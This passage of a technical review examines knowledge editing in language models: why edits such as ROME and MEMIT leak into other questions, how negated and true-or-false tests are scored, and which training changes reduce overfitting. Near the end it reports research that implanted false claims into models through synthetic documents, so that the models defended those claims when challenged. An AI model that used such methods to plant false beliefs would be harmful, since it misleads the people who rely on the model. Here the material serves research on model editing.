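Every editor cut the score by more than half on every model, and larger models were not consistently less affected. After ROME edits, GPT-J assigned an average probability of 48.4% to the edit target on these questions and 3.3% to the true answer.

The same-relation scores changed much less. With ROME, they fell from 82.43% to 80.26% on GPT-J and from 80.62% to 72.67% on GPT-NeoX.

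The results on the prefixed-fact test varied more. ROME lowered the score from 64.25% to 52.21% on Llama-3-8B, but from 58.34% to 8.84% on GPT-NeoX.

Wang and colleagues also tested WISE, which stores edits in a side memory and leaves the original weights unchanged. On GPT-J, it scored only 25.24% on same-subject questions, even though its paraphrase score was just 38.60%. Leaving the original weights unchanged is therefore not enough to keep an edit from affecting other questions about the same subject.

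General ability declined much less than knowledge of the edited subject. When Wang and colleagues put the edited sentence before questions from PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, ROME-edited GPT-J scored 74.4% and the unedited model 74.1%. The largest drop was from 76.5% to 64.7%, for GPT-NeoX after PMET edits. The edit target is not normally among the options in such a test, which may be why overfitting to it has so little effect.

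### RippleEdits scores from 2026

RippleEdits also measures whether an edit changes other facts about the same subject. For example, editing who the musician Prince's sibling is should not change the model's answer about who his mother was.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) applied this measure to 120 edits from the part of RippleEdits about well-known subjects. ROME scored 27% on GPT-2 XL and 53% on Llama-2-7B, and MEMIT scored 38% and 41%. Fine-tuning scored 52% and 53%, but only 30% and 48% of its edits succeeded, so its scores need the same caution as FT-L's.

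Cao and colleagues also tested in-context editing, which puts the new fact and worked examples into the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. On Llama-2-7B, 93% of the edits succeeded and 86% of the unrelated facts were preserved. This suggests that a model can use a new fact without losing the subject's other attributes. On GPT-2 XL, however, in-context editing preserved only 39% of the unrelated facts, so the advantage may depend on how well the model can use its prompt. These scores come without a baseline from the unedited model, so it is hard to tell how much of each shortfall the edit caused.

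*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports results for newer models, based on the text they generate. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 scored 41% and Llama-3 scored 65%. The test covers only edits that worked, which were 99% of the edits on Qwen2.5 and 44% on Llama-3, so the higher score for Llama-3 does not show that it is more resistant to overfitting.

The same paper gives scores of 51% to 73% for masked diffusion models, which fill in missing words and can read text in both directions. Their vector at the subject can therefore contain information about a relation that comes later, so the update-rule account would predict less leakage. The scores slightly support this prediction, but they too cover different subsets of edits, some as small as 18.

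Scores from recent papers also depend on how many edits the model has received. *MetaKE* (2026) follows the official RippleEdits procedure and tests each edit separately. *FisherEdit* (2026) applies the first 1,000 EVOKE edits in batches of 100 without resetting the model, then tests them all at the end. Its scores combine overfitting from each edit with damage accumulated over the series, so they are not comparable with the EVOKE results above.

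### What the scores miss

EVOKE, CounterFact_RS and the tests by Wang and colleagues all compare two probabilities, which does not directly show what an edited model would write. Before any edit, GPT-J already gives the edit target a higher probability than the correct answer on about a fifth of EVOKE's same-subject questions. The correct answer's probability averages about 7%, so it often would not appear in the output anyway. A small rise in the edit target's probability can therefore lower the score without changing the text the model produces.

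This objection is less serious for ROME, because the edit target has an average probability of 54%, so the model must often write it. The results on Llama-2-7B are also more convincing than those on GPT-J, since Llama-2-7B could already answer most of the questions before editing. On the same-subject test, ROME lowered Llama-2-7B's EOS from 97.38% to 45.63% and the average probability of the correct answer from 42.37% to 15.23%.

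The scores can also miss damage. On Llama-2-7B, FT-L left the same-subject EOS almost unchanged at 95.20%, but it lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 42.37% to 31.62%. The edit target gained less than half a percentage point, so nearly all the lost probability went to other continuations.

Sometimes the wrong answer is related to the edit target but not identical to it. After a ROME edit that made Messi a native speaker of Chinese, GPT-2 XL named Shanghai Shenhua as his club. CounterFact_RS compares only "FC Barcelona" with "Chinese", so the model could pass as long as it rated "FC Barcelona" more likely than "Chinese". The edit gives no reason to think that Messi has changed clubs, though one could defend the answer as an inference, since a native speaker of Chinese is more likely to play in China.

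Other errors have no obvious connection to the target. In a sample from Wang and colleagues, ROME was used to edit GPT-J so that the baseball player DeWayne Wise's position changed from outfielder to forward. The edited model then described him as a Polish international born in Sosnowiec. Comparisons with the word "forward" would not detect this error.

One alternative is to measure how much the model's predictions change, whatever the right answer is. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) compares this kind of score with accuracy against the true answers, while varying the strength of the term that protects unrelated knowledge. At the weakest setting, accuracy rose from 38.6% before the edit to 45.8%, even though the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in only 13.2% of cases. Measures of change, however, also penalise harmless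 differences and corrections.

The edits may also be unrepresentative of ordinary corrections, because the new answers are mostly false and were very unlikely before the edit. Installing such an answer takes a stronger update than installing one to which the model already gives a fair probability, so ordinary corrections might cause less overfitting.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence against this. They also tested ROME on a mixture of question-and-answer data and recent facts from Wikipedia, where the unedited model already scored 53% for efficacy. The same-subject score still fell from 68.19% to 18.81%. But they do not report the recent facts separately, so it is unclear how much a routine update would leak into other answers.

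## Negated and true-or-false questions

EVOKE and CounterFact_RS test for overfitting by changing the subject or the relation in a question. Another kind of test keeps both and adds the word "not". After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, a model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that edited models often do, and concluded that locate-then-edit methods have an intrinsic flaw. However, unedited models make the same kind of mistake, and the experiments support a narrower conclusion.

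### Four combinations of "is" and "is not"

Liu and colleagues tested MEMIT and eight related locate-then-edit methods, including PMET and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. From each of four datasets, they made 2,000 edits in successive batches of 100, so the results include any damage that built up over the batches.

In the Darrieux example, the old answer is "French" and the edit target is "English". The edit sentence can be affirmative ("is English") or negated ("is not English"), and so can the test prompt. In all four combinations, the score is the percentage of outputs that match the edit target exactly. A high score is a success when the edit and the test are both affirmative or both negated, and an error otherwise. The table shows the results for Llama-3 edited with MEMIT.

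| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The other editors did about as badly. After affirmative edits with these methods, Llama-3 gave the target on 67% to 77% of the negated Multi-CounterFact prompts and 83% to 89% of the negated ZsRE prompts. Qwen2.5 did so on 52% to 75% of the Multi-CounterFact prompts. Even with MEMIT-LTI, which Zhang and colleagues designed to reduce overfitting, the rate on Llama-3 was 66.9%, barely better than with MEMIT.

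The update rule helps explain this. In the Darrieux prompts, "not" comes after the subject, so only the later layers can take it into account.

Wiki-CounterFact is a large exception. No editor gave the target on more than 8.2% of its negated prompts with Llama-3, or 14.8% with Qwen2.5, although Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. At least on Llama-3, failed edits don't fully explain the low rates, since MEMIT scored 77.5% on the affirmative prompts. Although the model usually wrote something else, it gave the target a higher probability than the old answer on 80.3% of the negated prompts. That order is wrong, because "French" would be a correct completion after the edit and "English" would not.

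### How unedited models handle "not"

Liu and colleagues report no scores for unedited models on the negated prompts. The closest substitute is *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), in which Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked eight unedited models each question with and without a negation. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer under negation in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. For example, a model might still answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%.

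The closest match to the Darrieux prompts is a set of unfinished statements from RippleEdits, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". Unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct repeated its original answer on 86.5% of these, more than the 69.4% for MEMIT-edited Llama-3 on Multi-CounterFact. The comparison is rough because the model versions and the facts differ. Unedited Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, repeated its answer on only 47.5%, less than any of the nine editors scored with the older Qwen2.5 on Multi-CounterFact. Still, a high score on negated prompts is not in itself evidence that editing has damaged the model.

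The models in Yoon and colleagues' study were also more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it. A model can be much more confident in an edited fact than in an ordinary one, so it might repeat the edited fact when the question is negated for that reason alone, even if the fact is otherwise stored like any other.

Experiments on model internals in the same study suggest how this could happen. In Gemma 3-12B, negation works partly by making some later attention heads attend less to words such as "Spain", which carry information about the original answer. In one head, attention to these words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model avoided its original answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated that answer. If an edit makes the signal from "Darrieux" much stronger, the usual reduction may not be enough. Yoon and colleagues did not test edited models, so this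 link is an inference.

### What counts as a right answer

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt ending in "is not" has no single right completion. They count only the edit target as an error, so "German", "known" and gibberish would all pass.

Before the edit, "English" is a correct completion because Darrieux's mother tongue really is French, and an unedited model might write it often. Yoon and colleagues found that models given negated prompts tend to fall back on a default answer of the right type, which for languages could well be English. Without the unedited model's score on the same prompts, we cannot tell how many of the errors the edit caused.

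*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B before and after editing with ROME and MEMIT. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The increase in the target's likelihood on the negated prompt grew almost linearly with the increase on the original prompt. The edit is therefore at least partly responsible for the wrong answer.

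But Qin and colleagues also found that a fact and its negation had very similar gradients, so changing the weights to favour one would also favour the other. This suggests that the models already treated the two sentences much alike before the edit. A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies includes, would compare an edited fact with an unedited fact that the same model predicts just as confidently.

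### Edits that deny the target

The reverse combination, a negated edit with an affirmative test, gives better evidence of an association between subject and target. After the model is edited to reflect that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, "French" is still the sensible answer, and the test prompt contains no negation for the model to process incorrectly.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, which has the same first author, gives a baseline for this combination. Unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct preferred the target to the old answer on 7.6% of Multi-CounterFact edits. After negated edits with MEMIT, Liu and colleagues found that the model preferred the target on 93.8% of the affirmative prompts, so the edits had in effect installed the facts they denied.

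The model misreading the test prompt cannot explain this result. The loss rewards the word "English" after the edit prompt, whatever the whole sentence means, so the search finds a value that favours "English" in general. General weakness with negation could still contribute during the edit, because a model that distinguished "is" from "is not" more sharply might lead the search to a more selective value.

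### Judging the new fact true or false

The second experiment tests the same knowledge with a true-or-false question. The prompt instructs the model to act as a strict fact-checker and judge the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" with one word, "True" or "False". A model that has learned the new fact should answer "True". The table compares how often MEMIT-edited models did so with how often they produced the target on the ordinary prompt.

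| Dataset | Llama-3, gives target | Llama-3, answers "True" | Qwen2.5, gives target | Qwen2.5, answers "True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 64.6 | 93.4 | 37.3 |
| ZsRE | 95.4 | 64.4 | 96.5 | 48.8 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 14.9 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 13.6 |

The score dropped by between 17 and 64 percentage points on Llama-3 and between 44 and 56 on Qwen2.5. Most other editors showed similar drops, but AlphaEdit showed none with Llama-3 on Wiki-CounterFact, scoring 65.4% on the ordinary prompts and 65.8% on the true-or-false ones.

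The scoring makes the drop look somewhat larger than it is. Liu and colleagues leave out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, because these do not show that the edit changed anything. But they keep statements that the model called true before the edit and false afterwards, and count them as failures. Suppose a model calls 80 statements false and 20 true before the edits. Afterwards, it calls 40 of the 80 true and five of the 20 false. The edits worked on 50% of the statements that needed to change, but the reported score would be 40 out of 85, or 47%.

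The test also changes the form of the prompt. The editing methods optimised the model's completion of an unfinished statement, while the fact-checking prompt adds instructions and chat formatting. Liu and colleagues consider the two tasks about equally difficult, but they do not report how often the unedited models call the original facts true. Some of the drop may come from the new format, or from the request for strict fact-checking, which might make a model more likely to call any statement false.

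AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method, does better on multiple-choice questions. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and asked it to choose between options that included the old answer and the edit target. The unedited model chose the target on 33.7% of the questions, and the model edited with AlphaEdit chose it on 79.4%. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, which are not locate-then-edit methods, the figures were 41.9% and 37.3%. AlphaEdit had therefore changed more than how the model completes one sentence. But the options contain the words of the target, so a crude association between the subject and those words could also produce the right choice.

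### The comparison with adversarial attacks

Liu and colleagues explain their results by analogy with adversarial attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can add faint noise to a picture of a panda so that the classifier labels it a gibbon, although the picture looks the same to a person. Such attacks succeed because neural networks contain shortcuts from input to output that have little to do with meaning.

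They argue that knowledge editing similarly looks for a small change that produces a chosen output, but in the weights instead of the image. The objective specifies when the model should answer "English" but never when it shouldn't, so a shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English" satisfies it as well as real knowledge would. In their view, locate-then-edit methods make this worse by choosing the position with the most influence over the answer and largely bypassing the words between subject and answer. They conclude that precise editing and a full grasp of meaning are conflicting goals.

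The criticism of the objective is sound and matches what we would expect from the update rule. But the problem may not be intrinsic to locate-then-edit methods, because a developer can add the missing examples to the loss. The *Causal Path Alignment* experiments reduced leakage to other relations while still writing the edit at the subject, although they did not test negation.

The experiments also cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the editing position, because all nine editors belong to the same family and the comparison leaves out plain fine-tuning, which rewards the target in the same one-sided way. The Wiki-CounterFact results also fit the claim poorly, because the same editors with the same objective rarely gave the target after "is not".

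The analogy remains untested because Liu and colleagues measured the models' outputs, not the process behind them. A meaningless shortcut would explain the scores, but so would an ordinary memory of the fact, if the edit made that memory far too strong.

A weaker version of their claim has some support. An edit can be made less dependent on the subject by writing it at the last token of the prompt, where the model has already processed the relation and any negation. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that this works poorly for long series of edits, because many prompts end in words such as "is" and the edits interfere with one another. On Llama-3, the success rate fell to 54.7% after 300 edits, and the model was effectively unusable after 2,000. With edits at the subject, the same method could handle 10,000. Methods therefore don't have to write at the subject, but the obvious alternative supports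 far fewer edits.

Negated tests have not become standard. Two papers from November 2026, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* and *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, still measure success on the edit prompt, paraphrases and unrelated or neighbouring facts. The second uses the Darrieux edit as its example.

### Letting the model finish its answer

Most editing scores also depend on where the test ends. Many tests use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct earlier tokens. These tests end when the answer reaches the length of the target, so they miss anything the model would have written next.

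Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed these aids one at a time, using 3,000 question-and-answer edits to Llama-3-8B. For a corrected version of ROME, letting the model build on its own tokens lowered the score on bare questions only slightly, from 98.5% to 96.7%. When another language model judged the answers, letting the edited model continue to a natural stopping point lowered the score from 95.4% to 47.8% for ROME, and from 100% to 20.2% for a form of fine-tuning.

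Some of the extra text repeated the edit target. When asked who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. This resembles overfitting within a single answer, because the model continues to produce the target after it has answered the question. In other cases the model added irrelevant or false information, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

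Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the failures were repetitions, or how often an unedited model rambles after a correct answer. Some of the drop may have occurred because the model was not told to answer briefly. With task instructions in the prompt, ROME scored 55.6% when the model could finish its answer and 78.3% when the test cut the answer off.

Teacher forcing can also make a model seem to know an edit target before any edit. Gu and colleagues found that unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.7% on their ZsRE edits with teacher forcing and 18.1% without it. High ZsRE scores are therefore hard to interpret without the unedited model's score for comparison.

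Full answers would be especially informative for the negated prompts. A test that stops at "English" doesn't show whether the model would have continued with "but French". That continuation would suggest the model still had access to the old fact, and that "English" alone was a poor sign of what it had learned.

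## Trials of changes to the training signal

Edit overfitting appears to come from training only to make the edit target as probable as possible, such as "Steve Jobs" after a sentence about Microsoft. If so, changing the training goal or the training text should reduce it. Zhang and colleagues used EVOKE to test four standard remedies for overfitting and one they designed themselves. Other groups changed the loss or the training text in fine-tuning. The changes that helped most either kept the edit target from becoming too probable or showed the model other facts about the subject, but no trial on EVOKE brought same-subject scores back to the unedited model's level.

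### Four standard remedies

Norm limits, as in FT-L, cap the size of the update. When Zhang and colleagues loosened the cap, more edits succeeded and more of them carried over to paraphrases. But overfitting also grew, and it was already pronounced by the time the paraphrase score was satisfactory. The cap limits the update without regard to where the new answer is wrong, so it weakens both the edit and the overfitting.

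Batch editing installs many facts at once, which gives the editor more training examples. With MEMIT, the paraphrase score and most of the overfitting scores got slightly worse as the batch grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because each fact still has only its own few examples. MEMIT also searches for each fact's value separately before writing all the values together, so an edit about Amazon doesn't affect how strongly the value for Microsoft favours Steve Jobs.

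Spreading the update over more layers seemed to reduce overfitting. MEMIT leaks less than ROME on GPT-J, and one difference is that MEMIT changes six layers (3 to 8) instead of one. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of layers, always keeping layer 8 as the last. With more layers, the scores on the overfit tasks tended to improve, but the paraphrase score fell slightly.

However, they also changed another setting. MEMIT caps how far the search may move the value, and they kept the product of this cap and the number of layers constant, so an edit to three layers had twice the cap of an edit to six. A looser cap allows a stronger edit, and they had raised it on GPT-2 XL because too many edits were failing. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the tighter cap rather than from spreading the edit over more layers. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT leaks more than ROME, which also casts doubt on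 whether the number of layers matters much.

Zhang and colleagues tested data augmentation, which adds training sentences. For each edit, they had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases and ten factual statements about the same subject with other relations, such as "Microsoft is headquartered in Redmond". MEMIT normally searches for its value using the edit sentence and five copies of it with random text in front. In one trial, the researchers replaced the copies with five paraphrases. In another, they added five of the factual statements to the search.

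Training on paraphrases of the edit sentence made every score worse except the paraphrase score. A paraphrase such as "Microsoft was established by Steve Jobs" has the same subject and answer as the edit sentence, so it only reinforces the crude rule of producing "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft is mentioned.

Adding the other facts to the loss improved the scores on all four overfit tasks. The loss is now lower when the model completes "Microsoft is headquartered in" with "Redmond", so a value that yields "Steve Jobs" under every relation no longer has a low loss. The search has to find a value from which the later layers can produce different answers for different relations. The improvement is what the update rule predicts, since only the search changed.

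Part of the gain is close to teaching to the test, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the added facts in the same form as EVOKE's same-subject questions. They acknowledge that this directly helps on that test. The gains on the other three tasks are better evidence, because the added facts do not resemble the questions in those tasks. In practice, someone would also have to choose and check suitable facts for every edit.

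### Learn the Inference

An unedited model can often use a new fact sensibly when it appears in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' own method, Learn the Inference (LTI), uses the unedited model with the fact in its prompt as a teacher, and trains the edited model to match it when the prompt omits the fact.

The teacher reads "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs", followed by the edit prompt, "Microsoft was founded by". LTI records the teacher's vector at the last subject token in a layer above the edited one (layer 15 in GPT-J) and its probabilities for the next token. The model under edit reads only the edit prompt. As in ROME, gradient descent looks for a vector h to add to the MLP output at the last subject token, but it now minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

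L(h) = λ · L_subject + β · L_output + α · L_target

L_subject = KL( P_h(s | p) ‖ P(s | c + p) )

L_output = KL( P_h(· | p) ‖ P(· | c + p) )

L_target = averageⱼ [ −log P_h(o* | xⱼ + p) ]

Here p is the edit prompt, c is the "Imagine that" sentence, s is the vector at the last subject token in the higher layer, and each xⱼ is a random prefix. P refers to the unedited model and P_h to the model with h in place.

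- The subject loss keeps the information about Microsoft in the form that later layers would receive if the model had just read the new fact. The formula treats the two vectors as probability distributions.
- The output loss keeps the next-token probabilities close to the teacher's.
- The target loss is the first term of ROME's loss.

After the search, ROME or MEMIT writes the value into the weights as usual.

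The output loss and the target loss can conflict. The target loss keeps falling as the probability of "Steve Jobs" approaches 100%, but if the teacher gives that answer only 60%, the output loss is lowest at 60% and rises beyond that. LTI therefore limits how confident the edited model becomes. None of the three losses involves a question about another relation, so any protection for "Redmond" has to come from a less extreme value or from a subject vector closer to the teacher's.

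The table shows the effect on EVOKE's same-subject test and on paraphrases, in percent. A lower DP (the edit target's probability) and a higher EOS mean less overfitting. The rows are in order of α, the weight of the target loss.

| Model and editor | α | DP without → with LTI | EOS without → with LTI | Paraphrase without → with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 0.0625 | 54.15 → 10.18 | 6.77 → 28.38 | 99.27 → 96.27 |
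| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 0.125 | 39.09 → 9.06 | 23.36 → 47.60 | 96.80 → 91.71 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 0.125 | 22.68 → 7.39 | 25.98 → 38.21 | 92.73 → 90.16 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 0.15 | 35.39 → 19.05 | 21.83 → 30.79 | 96.27 → 92.10 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 0.25 | 33.45 → 19.96 | 17.69 → 29.91 | 95.23 → 91.03 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 0.35 | 21.82 → 14.30 | 45.63 → 57.42 | 93.60 → 89.42 |

LTI reduced leakage in every case but lowered paraphrase scores by three to five points. The edited models still fell far short of the unedited ones. On GPT-J with ROME, the EOS was 28.38%, compared with 80.35% for the unedited model, so the edit target was still more probable than the correct answer on about seven questions in ten. LTI raised the correct answer's average probability from 1.80% to 3.52%, about half the unedited model's 6.95%.

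On multi-hop questions, LTI lowered the probability of the wrong answer without raising that of the right one. For GPT-J with ROME, the average probability of the edit target fell from 41.03% to 11.12%. The probability of the correct new answer fell slightly, from 17.96% to 17.17%, while that of the pre-edit answer rose from 3.65% to 6.43%. All six combinations of model and editor show this pattern. Zhang and colleagues take their results to mean that overfitting suppresses correct answers, but here the correct answers became more likely only relative to the edit target.

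Zhang and colleagues removed the losses from LTI with ROME one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the output loss, the scores were about as bad as plain ROME's, even with the subject loss in place. Without the subject loss, the scores were worse than full LTI's but better than plain ROME's. The output loss therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the subject loss helps only when combined with it. The choice of layer for the subject loss made little difference.

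This suggests that LTI works largely by limiting the model's confidence in the edit target. The table supports this, since λ and β were the same throughout and the relative fall in DP grew as α decreased, from 34% at the highest α to 81% at the lowest. But these are only six cases, with different models and editors. A good control would be a plain ROME search that stops as soon as the target reaches the teacher's probability.

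Zhang and colleagues mention two limitations of LTI. It depends on the model's ability to use a fact in its prompt, so it may not work well on models that lack this ability or that keep producing certain old facts regardless of context. If the teacher still answers "Bill Gates", the output loss works against the edit. LTI is also meant for facts stated as triples, and it is unclear how to extend it to other knowledge.

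### Uneven fitting within the answer

Fine-tuning can also overfit some tokens of a new answer more than others. In *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found with Llama-2-7B that only some tokens of a new answer, often including the first, are improbable before the edit. The model may have to learn "Steve", but it probably already gives "Jobs" a high probability after "Steve". Ordinary fine-tuning still pushes the probability of both tokens towards 100% throughout training. By the time the model has learned "Steve", the probability it gives "Jobs" may be far above normal. Liu and colleagues call this heterogeneous token overfitting.

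One experiment measured loss during an edit with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. The loss on rephrased questions kept falling. The loss on questions that require reasoning from the new fact fell at first, then rose and ended well above its starting point, so the later training steps made this reasoning worse.

Their remedy, OVERTONE, gives each token a softer training target and stops training on it once the model is close enough. For the i-th token yᵢ of the answer, let πᵢ be the model's current prediction, δᵢ a distribution with all its probability on yᵢ, and fᵢ a copy of πᵢ without the least likely tokens. The loss is:

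ℓ = Σᵢ max( KL( tᵢ ‖ πᵢ ), ε )

The target distribution tᵢ is the mixture μδᵢ + (1 − μ)fᵢ if that makes yᵢ the most probable token, and δᵢ otherwise. The weight μ sets how far the mixture moves from the current prediction fᵢ towards δᵢ, which puts all probability on yᵢ. Once the divergence falls below ε, the loss for that token is constant, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient.

Suppose μ is 0.1 and, for simplicity, fᵢ equals πᵢ. If the model already gives "Jobs" a probability of 90% after "Steve", the new target is 91%, so close to the current prediction that training on this token will probably stop at once. Now suppose the model gives "Steve" 0.1% and "Bill" 95%. The mixture would give "Steve" about 10% and "Bill" about 86%, so "Bill" would still be the most probable token. OVERTONE therefore uses the full target of 100% until "Steve" is nearly as probable as "Bill", then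 switches to the mixture.

Liu and colleagues measured OVERTONE's effect on locality, which is how well answers to unrelated questions survive an edit. For LoRA on Llama-3-8B, OVERTONE raised locality from 9.02% to 57.54% on a set of false edits based on Wikidata, and from 38.85% to 93.13% on ZsRE. The gains on Llama-2-7B were similar. OVERTONE also improved FT-M, which fine-tunes a single layer, from 31.47% to 58.29% on the Wikidata edits to Llama-3. On the same edits, ROME scored 42.94% and MEMIT 42.73%.

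The edits still succeeded, with some loss on rephrased questions. For LoRA on Llama-2 and ZsRE, success on rephrased questions fell from 100% to 94.31%, while the score on reasoning questions rose from 23.34% to 61.16%. Reasoning improved much less elsewhere; on the Wikidata edits to Llama-3, for example, the score rose only from 71.10% to 72.80%.

Most of the gain seems to come from stopping early. In the same ZsRE setting, locality was 30.44% with plain LoRA, 41.08% with the softer targets but no stopping threshold, and 87.20% with both. Filtering out unlikely tokens mainly helped the edit succeed. Without the filter, success on rephrased questions dropped to 83.93%, although locality rose slightly to 90.36%.

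Heterogeneous token overfitting concerns how much probability a model assigns to the rest of an answer it has already begun, while the leakage that EVOKE measures concerns whether the answer appears after the wrong prompt. A single-token target has no later tokens to overfit, but it can still leak, as when "Rome" appears after "Obama was born in". Conversely, a model could assign far too much probability to "Jobs" after "Steve" without ever giving Steve Jobs as Microsoft's headquarters.

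The two problems probably share a cause, since both arise when training continues after the model has learned the answer. The stopping threshold also applies to single-token targets, so OVERTONE could reduce leakage too. But a locality score falls whenever an answer changes, whether or not the edit target replaced it, and Liu and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT only for comparison. Their results therefore provide no direct evidence about same-subject leakage after locate-then-edit methods.

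### Training on more varied text

Fine-tuning on one sentence until the model has learned it is an unusual way to train. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that fine-tuning has a poor reputation partly because editing studies train on each fact to completion before moving to the next. When they instead went through all the facts repeatedly in small batches, as is normal, fine-tuning became much more effective. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports that the accuracy, paraphrase and locality scores of a fine-tuning method for facts in free text stayed stable for batches of 1 to 100 edits. Both results concern large numbers of edits, so they may not reveal much about how far a single new answer spreads.

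Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured this spread directly in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of twelve keywords, and trained a model on one text at a time, mixed with other training data. One text about hurricanes ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming, and measure it by how many times more probable the keyword becomes after unrelated prompts on the same theme. Priming resembles the same-relation leakage that fine-tuning causes on EVOKE.

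Priming was much stronger when the model had given the keyword a low probability in its text before training. When that probability was above about one in a thousand, there was very little priming. This pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, which suggests that fine-tuning on an ordinary correction would leak less than fine-tuning on the improbable edits in most benchmarks. The tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that this may not hold for ROME.

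Sun and colleagues tested whether the keyword's improbability itself caused the priming by rewriting the 48 texts that had caused the most priming to make the keyword less surprising. For example, one text stated that a ripe banana is vermilion. The new version first calls it "a bright red-orange color" and then names vermilion as the more accurate word. This "stepping-stone" rewriting reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in Gemma-2B and Llama-7B, and the models still learned the original text. Simple rewording, or adding consequences of the claim, reduced priming less.

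Rewording helped in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but paraphrases made overfitting worse in EVOKE. The two experiments used different editors and measures, which may explain the difference. With MEMIT, the paraphrases all strengthen the value stored for one subject. Sun and colleagues used gradient training and tested prompts that shared only the keyword's theme with the text, so varying the words around the keyword could weaken its link to any one of those words.

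They also reduced priming without changing the text, by undoing the largest 8% of the weight changes after training. Priming fell by a median of 96% in PaLM-2, about 70% in Gemma-2B and about 50% in Llama-7B, while memory for the original text stayed largely intact. They have no explanation for this effect. They tested memory on the original wording, so the edits could often fail on paraphrases, as FT-L's do.

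In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, for each false claim, and then fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on them. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim. The trained models used the claim in related tasks and usually defended it when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on the same claims, even with many differently worded edits for each one. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, though, because the claims were detailed stories that do not break down easily into triples.

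Training only on documents still caused leakage, in which a model mentions the trained topic where it isn't called for. After training on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model might bring it up when asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced these mentions by adding an equal number of ordinary web pages to the training data. They got a further reduction by starting every document with the same tag and leaving the tag out of the loss. The model can then learn to raise the topic after the tag instead of everywhere. Even with both measures, the models mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

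Varied documents help a model use a new fact more widely. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but replaced paraphrases of one description with documents written from many different prompts. Answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the models became much better at applying the claim to related problems. The result does not show that varied documents stop a model from using the fact in the wrong place.

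Cutting the number of documents from 40,000 to 8,000 strongly reduced unwanted mentions but also weakened the model's belief in the claim. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or adding unrelated text reduced the trace that the claim left in the model's internal vectors, but both changes also affected belief. In a small model, however, Slocum and colleagues found that adding web text to 8,000 documents reduced the trace and preserved belief.

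A much smaller experiment supports adding examples of facts that should stay the same. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a model with 31 million weights on artificial facts about 120,000 subjects, each with six relations. To change one fact by fine-tuning, they mixed repeats of the new fact, other facts with the same object, and random facts from the original training data in a 2:1:4 ratio. Single edits made with this mixture succeeded while overall accuracy stayed high. They describe the unchanged facts as essential for preserving the rest of the model's knowledge.

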